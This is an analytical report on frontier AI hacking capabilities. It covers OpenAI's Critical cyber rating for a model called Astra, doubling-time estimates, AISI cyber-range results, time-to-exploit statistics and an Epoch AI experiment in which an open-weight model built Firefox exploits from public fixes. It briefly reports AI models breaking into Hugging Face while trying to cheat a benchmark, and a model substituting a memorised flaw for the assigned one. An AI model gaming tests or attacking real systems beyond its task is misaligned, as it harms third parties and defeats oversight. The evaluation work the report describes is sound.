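For the next six months, OpenAI relied on safeguards to prevent misuse of High-level skills, but it still relied on its models not being capable enough to reach Critical. On 7 August, it announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. It reached this conclusion after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

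The 2025 framework called for halting development until OpenAI had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

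OpenAI based that finding on benchmarks, tests led by its own experts and an outside evaluation by Irregular. It replaced the benchmarks it had used for High because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. One replacement was ExploitBench, the staged test on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Astra scored 100% across its 41 flaws. The scoring is generous, since a model gets five attempts at each flaw and needs only one complete exploit for full marks. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead.

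To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time, more than three times as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (11.5%), according to Penligent, a security vendor that cites OpenAI's launch figures. That comparison is more useful than Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0%. The fall doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the newer test appears to count only complete exploits and to average over attempts (39% of 20 is not a whole number).

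Both benchmarks start from flaws that somebody else has found, whereas the Critical threshold is largely about finding new ones. The expert-led tests came closer to measuring that. OpenAI's researchers gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, along with common research tools and up to 64 subagents. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public one. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. A tester who stopped after one day would have recorded a failure on the browser, so the time allowed could have changed the finding.

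Irregular's results fit the Critical label less well. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven in the hardest class. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra exploited a browser in these tests, the sandbox that normally contains the damage from such an attack was switched off.

Seven failures are too few to show that Astra can't break hardened systems, but Irregular's results don't confirm that it can either. The evidence that it can comes mainly from two targets that OpenAI tested itself, whereas the threshold refers to "many" systems. Another internal test provides some evidence of breadth. Astra broke 10 of 22 software targets in that test, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. However, OpenAI doesn't depend on those software components for its own security,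 so they may be easier to break than the critical systems in the definition. Astra is plainly a large advance, but the published evidence that it meets the full definition of Critical is weaker than readers would expect from the label.

### What "cannot rule out" changes

In an inability argument, the burden of proof is on the developer to show that the model is safe. Waiting for proof that a model has crossed a threshold reverses that burden, because any gap in the evidence then counts in favour of release. OpenAI keeps the burden on itself by acting when it cannot rule a capability out. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has done so "even in the absence of direct evidence" that a model had crossed a threshold.

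Suppose testers estimate a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that acts only when the chance exceeds 50% would release the model without further safeguards, while one that requires the chance to be below 5% would treat it as dangerous. The second company will sometimes restrict a harmless model, which is a real drawback because safeguards against attackers also slow down people who defend networks.

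Under OpenAI's rule, the date of a designation shows when tests could no longer rule out a capability, which may be before the model has it. With Astra, the positive finding came 25 days after "cannot rule out". The date also depends on how hard the tests are. If two companies have equally capable models, the one with easier tests will be the first that can't rule out danger, because its model will reach the top of the scale sooner. A company that follows OpenAI's rule therefore has a reason to build harder tests, while a company that waits for proof of danger has a reason to test less, since that can postpone safeguards.

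### Why similar models get different labels

Anthropic restricted a model more tightly than OpenAI did. In April 2026, it decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and used it for defensive work instead. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. Mythos Preview's successor was released in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners, according to Anthropic. Both are configurations of the same underlying model, so Fable 5 still has dangerous cyber skills, and the public relies on its safeguards for protection from them.

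The label a company gives a model is a poor guide to who can use it. Mythos Preview was only somewhat ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, yet Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 behind filters. In September, OpenAI gave Astra its highest label and released it broadly, limiting only the most advanced cyber work to approved users.

This is partly because the labels measure different things. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns what a model can do to hardened systems, while Google DeepMind's level concerns expected real-world harm. A model with remarkable skills could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if defenders were well prepared for those skills. Companies also require different amounts of proof and give models different amounts of time on a test before counting it as a failure.

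Each company also decides much of this for itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. OpenAI publishes more of its evidence on Astra and brought in Irregular, but an internal group still advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both consider what rivals have already released when deciding which safeguards a model needs, so two companies may require different safeguards even if they agree about a model's abilities. Google DeepMind reasons that if equally capable public models have few protections, releasing its own adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk would not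 rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival. The first company to reach a dangerous capability may therefore face a stricter standard than later ones.

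## How fast is the success rate rising?

Until early 2026, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete was doubling roughly every five to eight months, depending on who measured it and when. Progress has been faster with models released since April 2026, but nobody can say how much faster because these models solve nearly everything in the tests behind those estimates.

### From task lengths to a growth rate

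It is hard to measure growth with a single set of tasks, because tasks that challenge this year's models were often impossible for last year's. Researchers instead measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research non-profit, uses this method for software engineering, and others have adopted it for hacking.

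*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate is based on AISI's "narrow" suite of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Testers then ran the model on every task and recorded how often it succeeded at each length. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so they fitted a falling curve to the results and found the length at which it crosses 80%. The figure applies only to tasks like those in the suite, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since models fail some tasks that people finish quickly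 and have no trouble with others that people find hard.

The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months, after *m* months it is *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*).

A horizon is not a success rate, but one can be converted into the other. A common choice of curve is

odds of success = (horizon ÷ task length)^*k*

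where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the horizon is the one at 50% reliability, and *k* sets how sharply success falls off with length. The table applies this to a task that takes an expert 16 hours, with two invented values of *k*.

| 50% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task, gradual curve (*k* = 1) | Success on a 16-hour task, steep curve (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
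| 1 hour | 6% | 0.4% |
| 2 hours | 11% | 1.5% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 67% | 80% |

On the steep curve, a steady doubling of the horizon looks like a sudden jump to anyone who watches only the 16-hour task. The success rate on that task stays near zero for a long time, then rises from 6% to 20% in one doubling and to 50% in the next. A developer that starts building safeguards at 6% and needs six months to finish would be done before the rate reached 20% if the horizon doubled every eight months, but not if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI has published both doubling times.

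### The published doubling times

Sean Peters made an early estimate for hacking in June 2025, in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. It used five existing benchmarks, whose tasks would take experts from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters lists the single-shot evaluations among the limitations of that estimate.

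The follow-up came from Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that grew out of this work, as Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The study covered 291 tasks and involved ten professional security practitioners. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus measured a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of about three hours.

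AISI lowered its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The earlier estimate was the same at 50% and 80% reliability. The later one covers the period since reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

| Estimate | Reliability | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
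| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, from 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, from 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR's software tasks, from late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the choice of starting date. Lyptus got its slower figure by including GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of about 30 seconds. Growth from 30 seconds to three hours is about eight and a half doublings in seven years, or one every ten months, but the doublings came faster toward the end. The figure since 2024 is the better guide for forecasting the next year.

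AISI calculated the last row from METR's results. METR uses its own tasks to test software engineering, a broader skill than hacking, so the similar rate is some evidence that AISI's trend isn't specific to its own exercises. The two results aren't fully independent, because both organisations use the same method on many of the same companies' models. AISI also left out each model in turn to check whether its trend depended on any one of them, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

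### How much the budget matters

Every horizon depends on how much computing the testers allow. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million tokens to 10 million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress in new models.

Some of that gain may come from retrying tasks rather than from the extra tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, describes the larger budget as a rerun of the tasks the model had failed, and a second attempt helps even on the old budget. If each task originally got one attempt and the two attempts were independent, the retry alone would lift a 3.1-hour horizon to about 4.8 hours on the steep curve above, or 7.5 hours on the gradual one. Real attempts at the same task are far from independent, so the effect of retrying is probably smaller,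 but the 10.5-hour figure still doesn't isolate the effect of five times the tokens.

AISI kept to 2.5 million tokens because a fixed cap makes old and new models comparable, and without one the newest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, forty times as many, and expects performance to keep improving with more.

AISI reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so the 2.5-million-token cap reduces new models' horizons by a larger proportion than old models' and makes the measured doubling time longer. An attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, so the success rate for attackers has probably been rising faster than the published doubling times imply.

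### How badly a trend can miss

AISI describes its exponential fit as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". That warning proved necessary in spring 2026. The following calculation is an illustration, not an AISI forecast.

The two leading models of April 2026 did better than a doubling time of either 8 or 4.7 months would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability in the autumn of 2025. Over the seven months to April, that horizon would grow to about 29 minutes at the slower rate and about 45 minutes at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token cap.

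If the 80% horizon had really reached eight hours, the faster projection was more than ten times too low. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires nearly five doublings, which would take about two years at 4.7 months per doubling and more than three years at 8 months.

We can be more confident that the projection was too low than about how far off it was. Six tasks are very few, so a model that can solve only 80% of such tasks would still have about a one in four chance of solving all six. AISI has few human timings for these tasks, so some may be easier than their stated length suggests. Starting the projection from a single model also adds error, because if Sonnet 4.5 happened to fall below the fitted curve, the projection was too low from the start.

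None of this would raise the projection from 45 minutes to several hours, and neither would the usual statistical checks. AISI got a range of 4.1 to 5.0 months by leaving out one model at a time, which gives a projection of 42 to 52 minutes. That range measures how well the curve fits past models. It doesn't account for the next model departing from the curve, the error that a developer planning safeguards most needs to worry about.

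AISI's suite cannot provide a better curve for the next forecast either. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and when a model succeeds at nearly every task, the results don't show how long tasks must be before its success rate starts to fall. When AISI published these results, it said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

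### Was Mythos Preview an exception?

Some sceptics thought there had been no break and argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026).

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one scale so that it could compare models tested on different benchmarks and keep any single saturated benchmark from dominating the result. Most of the benchmarks measure how well models develop exploits for known flaws rather than find new flaws. Scores on the combined scale had risen along a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

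Mythos Preview looked close to GPT-5.5 in the sceptics' comparison because some testers had used an early version, which really was close. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Several of the tests were also too nearly solved to separate two strong models, but newer tests, including ExploitGym, could. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow the kind of exploit the test requires. If 65% do, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the achievable tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 21%, compared with 13%.

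The evidence was much weaker for the other half of Anthropic's claim, vulnerability discovery. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just as Anthropic's partners began using the model. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use for that work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

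Results since June support the finding on exploits and suggest that Mythos Preview was not an outlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored above Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on AISI's narrow tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If the old trend had resumed, other models would not have caught up with Mythos Preview until around November. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Epoch AI also places GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the newer tests that had distinguished between the models in June.

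The security company Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests models on complete operations, shows the same change, measured as a plain success rate. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, completed none of the scenarios. In Epoch AI's June compilation, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. Irregular confirmed that the figures from different developers are comparable.

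In July, OpenAI reported the incident named in the title of Epoch AI's follow-up. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The attack relied on at least three previously unknown flaws, so the models had both discovered and exploited weaknesses in real systems. Epoch AI argues in hindsight that the benchmarks had already given reason to expect this. The June review, however, had warned before the incident that such skills, if widely available, would likely lead to more successful attacks unless people patched much faster. A single incident doesn't provide a success rate or show whether Mythos Preview was much better at discovery than earlier models, so the June verdict on that question is still "unclear".

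### Whole networks

Testers have moved to larger exercises as short ones have become too easy for AI models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Axios quotes in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warns that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over without help.

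The first two ranges are called The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The later version of Mythos Preview captured The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. By July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly always finish it. No model solved Cooling Tower until the later version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks are small and contain weaknesses that AISI planted, and the model starts with access to the network.

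AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately add a way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the outcome of the first tests on 1 December.

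| Model | Released | Runs that captured the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker would pay than the run that press reports emphasized, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

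The success rate rose from zero to 100% of completed runs between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which were released about two months apart. That gap is shorter than any doubling time in the table of estimates. Success on a long task rises this abruptly when the curve is steep, although AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the maximum success rate, so the next improvement was in cost, which fell by about 60% from one Astra to the next. Once a model nearly always succeeds, an attacker gains mainly by paying less per target and can therefore afford more targets.

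Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times. More importantly, all the runs were on one network, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would capture a different one. AISI also can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the result can't be used to calculate a new doubling time.

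Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI defenders to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. An error in the set-up also let the models reach protected internal services from the start. The models still had no login details, but AISI treats the result as if they had started with a foothold inside the company. The next version of the range will have separate tests for breaking into the network and moving around inside it.

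AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the success rates don't apply to someone using the public version.

Other features probably held the models back. The models had no internet access and no human to steer them, and a small network offers fewer ways in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI wants readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks they support OpenAI's Critical rating for the model.

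Zero Energy adds to a run of forecasts that all underestimated AI models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI has raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. If the errors were random, some models would have fallen short of expectations. The 4.7-month figure is therefore better treated as the slow end of the plausible values than as the middle.

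The best reason for caution about real attacks is that researchers have done little testing against an opponent who fights back. Booz Allen included a defended network in its ranking of models, and only Claude Mythos got to the end when the models had to work without supporting software. The ranking depended heavily on that restriction, as the title of The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* indicates. Irregular tests evasion separately, and this skill, which matters much more when somebody is watching the network, improved least. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%, while the success rate on Irregular's short exercises in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%.

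## What do time-to-exploit figures measure, and what do they say about AI?

Time-to-exploit is the interval between a flaw's patch or publication and the first known attack on it. It is measured from real attacks, unlike benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do in tests. In the best-known series, from Google's security firm Mandiant, the average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to an estimated −7 days in 2025. AI probably didn't cause most of this fall, which came before models could write working exploits. Some of the fall may also come from a change in which flaws Mandiant counted. Experiments from 2026 are better evidence that AI can speed attackers up. In one, a freely downloadable model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks within two days.

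### How Mandiant calculates its average

Rigby's *Time-To-Exploit* gives Mandiant's two earliest averages, SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the next two, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the latest two.

| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
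| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Mandiant counts the days from the release of a patch to the first exploitation it can date. Attacks on zero-days come before the patch, so they count as negative days, and only they can bring the average below zero. Often only the month or quarter of the first attack is known, and Mandiant then assumes the latest plausible date. It also misses undiscovered attacks. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that the company therefore considers its figures conservative, meaning that attackers were probably faster than the figures suggest.

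Mandiant changed how it chose flaws after its early work. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) studied 60 flaws that either came under attack or received a CVE number between January 2018 and September 2019. The set could therefore include old flaws that attackers had only just begun to use. It included at least two, with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012, and Mandiant first observed attacks on them in 2019. For 2021–22 and for 2023, Mandiant counted only flaws disclosed in those years, so its October 2024 report on 2023 could not include delays of two years or more.

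In a set of 60 flaws, one that attackers first exploit seven years after its patch adds about 43 days to the mean. Metrick and colleagues published neither an average nor a rule for outliers, so it is unclear whether the 63-day figure includes such flaws. If it does, a few of them could account for much of the figure.

The shares of flaws exploited within a week or a month are less sensitive to outliers than Mandiant's average, and they changed much less. In the 2018–19 set, 42% of the flaws were n-days. Attackers exploited 12% of the whole set within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month, so they exploited about 29% of the n-days within a week and 64% within a month. For 2023, CPO Magazine gives 29% and 56%. The samples are small, at about 25 and 41 n-days, so the difference at one month could be chance. But they show no sign that attackers became quicker to exploit newly patched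 flaws, even though Mandiant's average fell from 63 days to 5 over the same years.

The range had shrunk at its slow end. In earlier years, at least a quarter of exploited flaws had their first known attack more than six months after disclosure. In 2023, only two of the 41 n-days took that long. Attackers may have become quicker to exploit flaws, but the shorter observation period would also have excluded many of the slowest cases.

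Zero-days' share of the exploited vulnerabilities also rose, from 58% in 2018–19 to 61–62% in the following years and 70% in 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers exploit zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch and n-days an average of 117 days after it. The overall average would then be 32 days with 62% zero-days and 21 days with 70%, even though no attacker had become faster. With these invented averages, the change in share would account for 11 of the 27 days' difference between Mandiant's 2021–22 and 2023 figures.

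Attackers were not moving steadily towards zero-days, either. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reports that Google counted 97 exploited zero-days in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022 but fewer than the record 106 in 2021. Defenders had also become better at noticing zero-day attacks, which may account for part of the increase.

### What a negative average means

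In an invented example, attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch is released, a second 10 days before, a third on the day of release, a fourth 5 days after and a fifth 30 days after. The mean time-to-exploit is −7 days and the median is 0. The mean is negative only because of the first flaw, and would be about +6 days without it.

In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the actual average of −7 days to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That was already true in 2018–19, when Mandiant's average was 63 days. More than half of the flaws that Metrick and colleagues studied from that period were zero-days, so the median flaw was attacked before its patch was released. The average fell below zero in 2024 without a matching change in what typically happened to an exploited flaw.

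A negative number also depends on how long the supplier takes to release a patch, so slow suppliers make attackers look faster. If attackers start using a flaw on 1 March, the figure is −10 days if the patch comes out on 11 March and −60 days if it comes out on 30 April.

Thorough investigation also lowers the average time-to-exploit. In September 2025, a criminal group sent extortion emails claiming to have stolen documents from users of Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant later found evidence that a flaw in the software had been successfully exploited as early as August. If Mandiant had missed that evidence, the statistics would have recorded a later first attack, and the average would have been slightly higher.

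### Why other sources give such different numbers

VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), measures the time from a flaw's publication until it qualifies for that list. Its median was 120 days in 2025, while Mandiant's estimate for the same year is −7 days. The security company Rapid7 measures the time until a flaw appears on the list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its median is a few days. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* cites an average that fell from 745 days to 44 in about five years.

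| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Statistic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known exploitation | Mean | −1 day (2024) to −7 (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Publication | KEV status at VulnCheck | Median | 120 days (2025) to 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Median | 8.5 days to 5.0 |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Mean | 61 days to 28.5 |
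| TechRadar | Public disclosure | Observed exploitation | Mean | 745 days to 44 |

All of these can be correct at once, because the number for a single flaw depends on which dates are used. Suppose a supplier announces and patches a flaw on day 0, and attackers first use it on day 10. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes its entry on day 15, and CISA lists the flaw on day 40. The time-to-exploit is 10 days if counted from the patch. It is −5 days if counted from the database entry, which makes the flaw look like a zero-day even though a patch was available. Counting from the patch to CISA's listing gives 40 days.

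The delay in this example is realistic. Tenable's *cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found that flaws took 15 days on average to appear in the NVD. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, nevertheless starts counting at the NVD's publication date and labels a flaw a zero-day if the first exploit came earlier. It also replaces negative values with zero when it calculates medians, so its median can never fall below zero. Replacing the negative values for the five invented flaws in the same way would change their mean from −7 days to +7.

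Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, criticises the tracker for treating a CVE's publication as the moment of public disclosure, when the two can happen on different dates. Jericho also objects that the tracker never properly defines a "weaponized" exploit. It excludes code that merely demonstrates a flaw, but a reader can't tell exactly what it includes.

VulnCheck's median is long mainly because its list includes old flaws. VulnCheck groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation first emerges, so a flaw published in 2015 can count towards 2025 with a time-to-exploit of ten years. Yet 28.9% of the flaws it added in 2025 were exploited on or before the day they were published. People could therefore cite the same list to argue that attackers strike immediately or that they take four months.

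In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's median time-to-exploit fell to 80 days, which suggests faster attackers, but the share of flaws exploited on or before publication also fell, to 23.4%, which suggests the reverse. Attackers may have been exploiting published flaws sooner while making relatively less use of zero-days. AI that helps people exploit known flaws would produce that pattern, but so would VulnCheck adding fewer very old flaws or noticing exploitation sooner. Half a year of data isn't enough to tell which happened.

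Even one company's figures may not be comparable across years. Rapid7's recent median of 5.0 days does not show that attackers have slowed down since 2022, when Rapid7 (2023) reported a median of one day. The 2022 median measures time to exploitation, while the recent one measures time to a listing. The 2022 median also covers only 50 flaws, which Rapid7 picked because they were especially notable. Attackers exploited 28 of them (56%) within a week of disclosure. Rapid7's more recent summary clearly uses different counting rules, since it counts only seven exploited flaws for all of 2022 and reports twentyfold growth from that number by 2025.

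### Selection effects

These averages all leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. An average of five days therefore measures how quickly attackers got to the flaws they used, and is not the time before somebody attacks a newly published flaw. If attackers gave up on difficult flaws and exploited only easy ones, the average would fall even though most flaws had become less dangerous.

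Recent flaws have had less time to be exploited, which makes attackers look faster in recent years. Suppose attackers' speed never changes, and each year brings five flaws that they first exploit 5, 30, 100, 400 and 800 days after disclosure. One year after disclosure, an analyst sees only the first three exploits, which took an average of 45 days. After three years, all five are visible and the average is 267 days. Attackers will therefore seem to have sped up when an analyst compares recent flaws with older ones, unless both sets are followed for the same length of time.

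Another problem is that listing dates show when CISA added a flaw to its list, not when the attack took place. The fall in Rapid7's median from 8.5 to 5.0 days could mean that attackers moved faster, that victims reported attacks sooner, or that CISA processed the reports more quickly. Rapid7 also found that the number of newly disclosed, high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. With such a large increase, the types of flaws probably changed too, so the medians for the two years may not be comparable.

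### Did AI cause the fall?

Mandiant's average time-to-exploit fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023, when models could barely exploit anything. Most models scored zero on Meta's exploitation puzzles as late as 2024, and GPT-4o was still failing rewritten teaching exercises in the spring of 2025. AI-written exploits can therefore explain at most a small part of the decline up to 2023.

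The last six-day drop in average time-to-exploit, from −1 to −7 days, came in a year when models improved quickly, but Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard AI as the direct cause of that year's breaches. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes attackers using AI to speed up scouting targets, deceiving people and developing malware, but attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. A six-day drop could also easily happen without AI. In a set of 138 flaws, the number Mandiant studied for 2023, the average would fall by about six days if exploitation of just five zero-days began 166 days earlier.

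Attackers have other ways to speed up. In the same report, the median time between one group's break-in and its handover of access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to a change in how the groups work together. The first group used to sell its access later on underground markets, but now it often installs its partner's malware during the original break-in.

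Time-to-exploit would also be slow to show AI's influence, because it depends only on when the first attacker exploits a flaw. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch, and three more did afterwards. If AI had enabled 300 more groups to exploit the flaw after the patch, its time-to-exploit would have been the same. This is true of every zero-day, and zero-days made up 70% of the 2023 set.

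Suppose AI lets attackers exploit any patched flaw on the day of the patch. In the example of five invented flaws, the delays of 5 and 30 days would both drop to zero. The mean would fall from −7 to −14 days, but the median would stay at 0. A forecaster who watched only the median would not see that the delay protecting people after a patch had disappeared.

AI's effect should be easiest to see in flaws that are hard to exploit. Help Net Security describes Mandiant's comparison of two cases from 2023. Attackers quickly exploited a simple flaw in a payment add-on for WordPress websites once an exploit was public. They took much longer to exploit a complex flaw in Fortinet's network security software, even though it got immediate attention and also had public exploits. The need for skill and effort seems to have caused much of that delay, and a capable model can supply both.

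### Turning published fixes into exploits

Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. With open-source software, they can often do this before users can protect themselves, because developers publish the corrected code before they ship it in an update. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Epoch AI set out to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it gave the model only information that was public when that version came out, and up to 48 hours to produce a working attack in an offline test environment.

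GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six. Visiting a prepared web page would have been enough for the attack to read a file from the user's computer and send it to the attacker. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers, and the model never refused. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser, on which the researchers also spent about $100,000.

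The $1,000 covers only the final attack on each version. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including the test environment and preliminary experiments, or over $16,000 per version. An attacker starting from scratch would have to pay some of that too. But these are mostly one-off costs, so the cost per attack would fall towards $1,000 for an attacker who kept targeting new releases.

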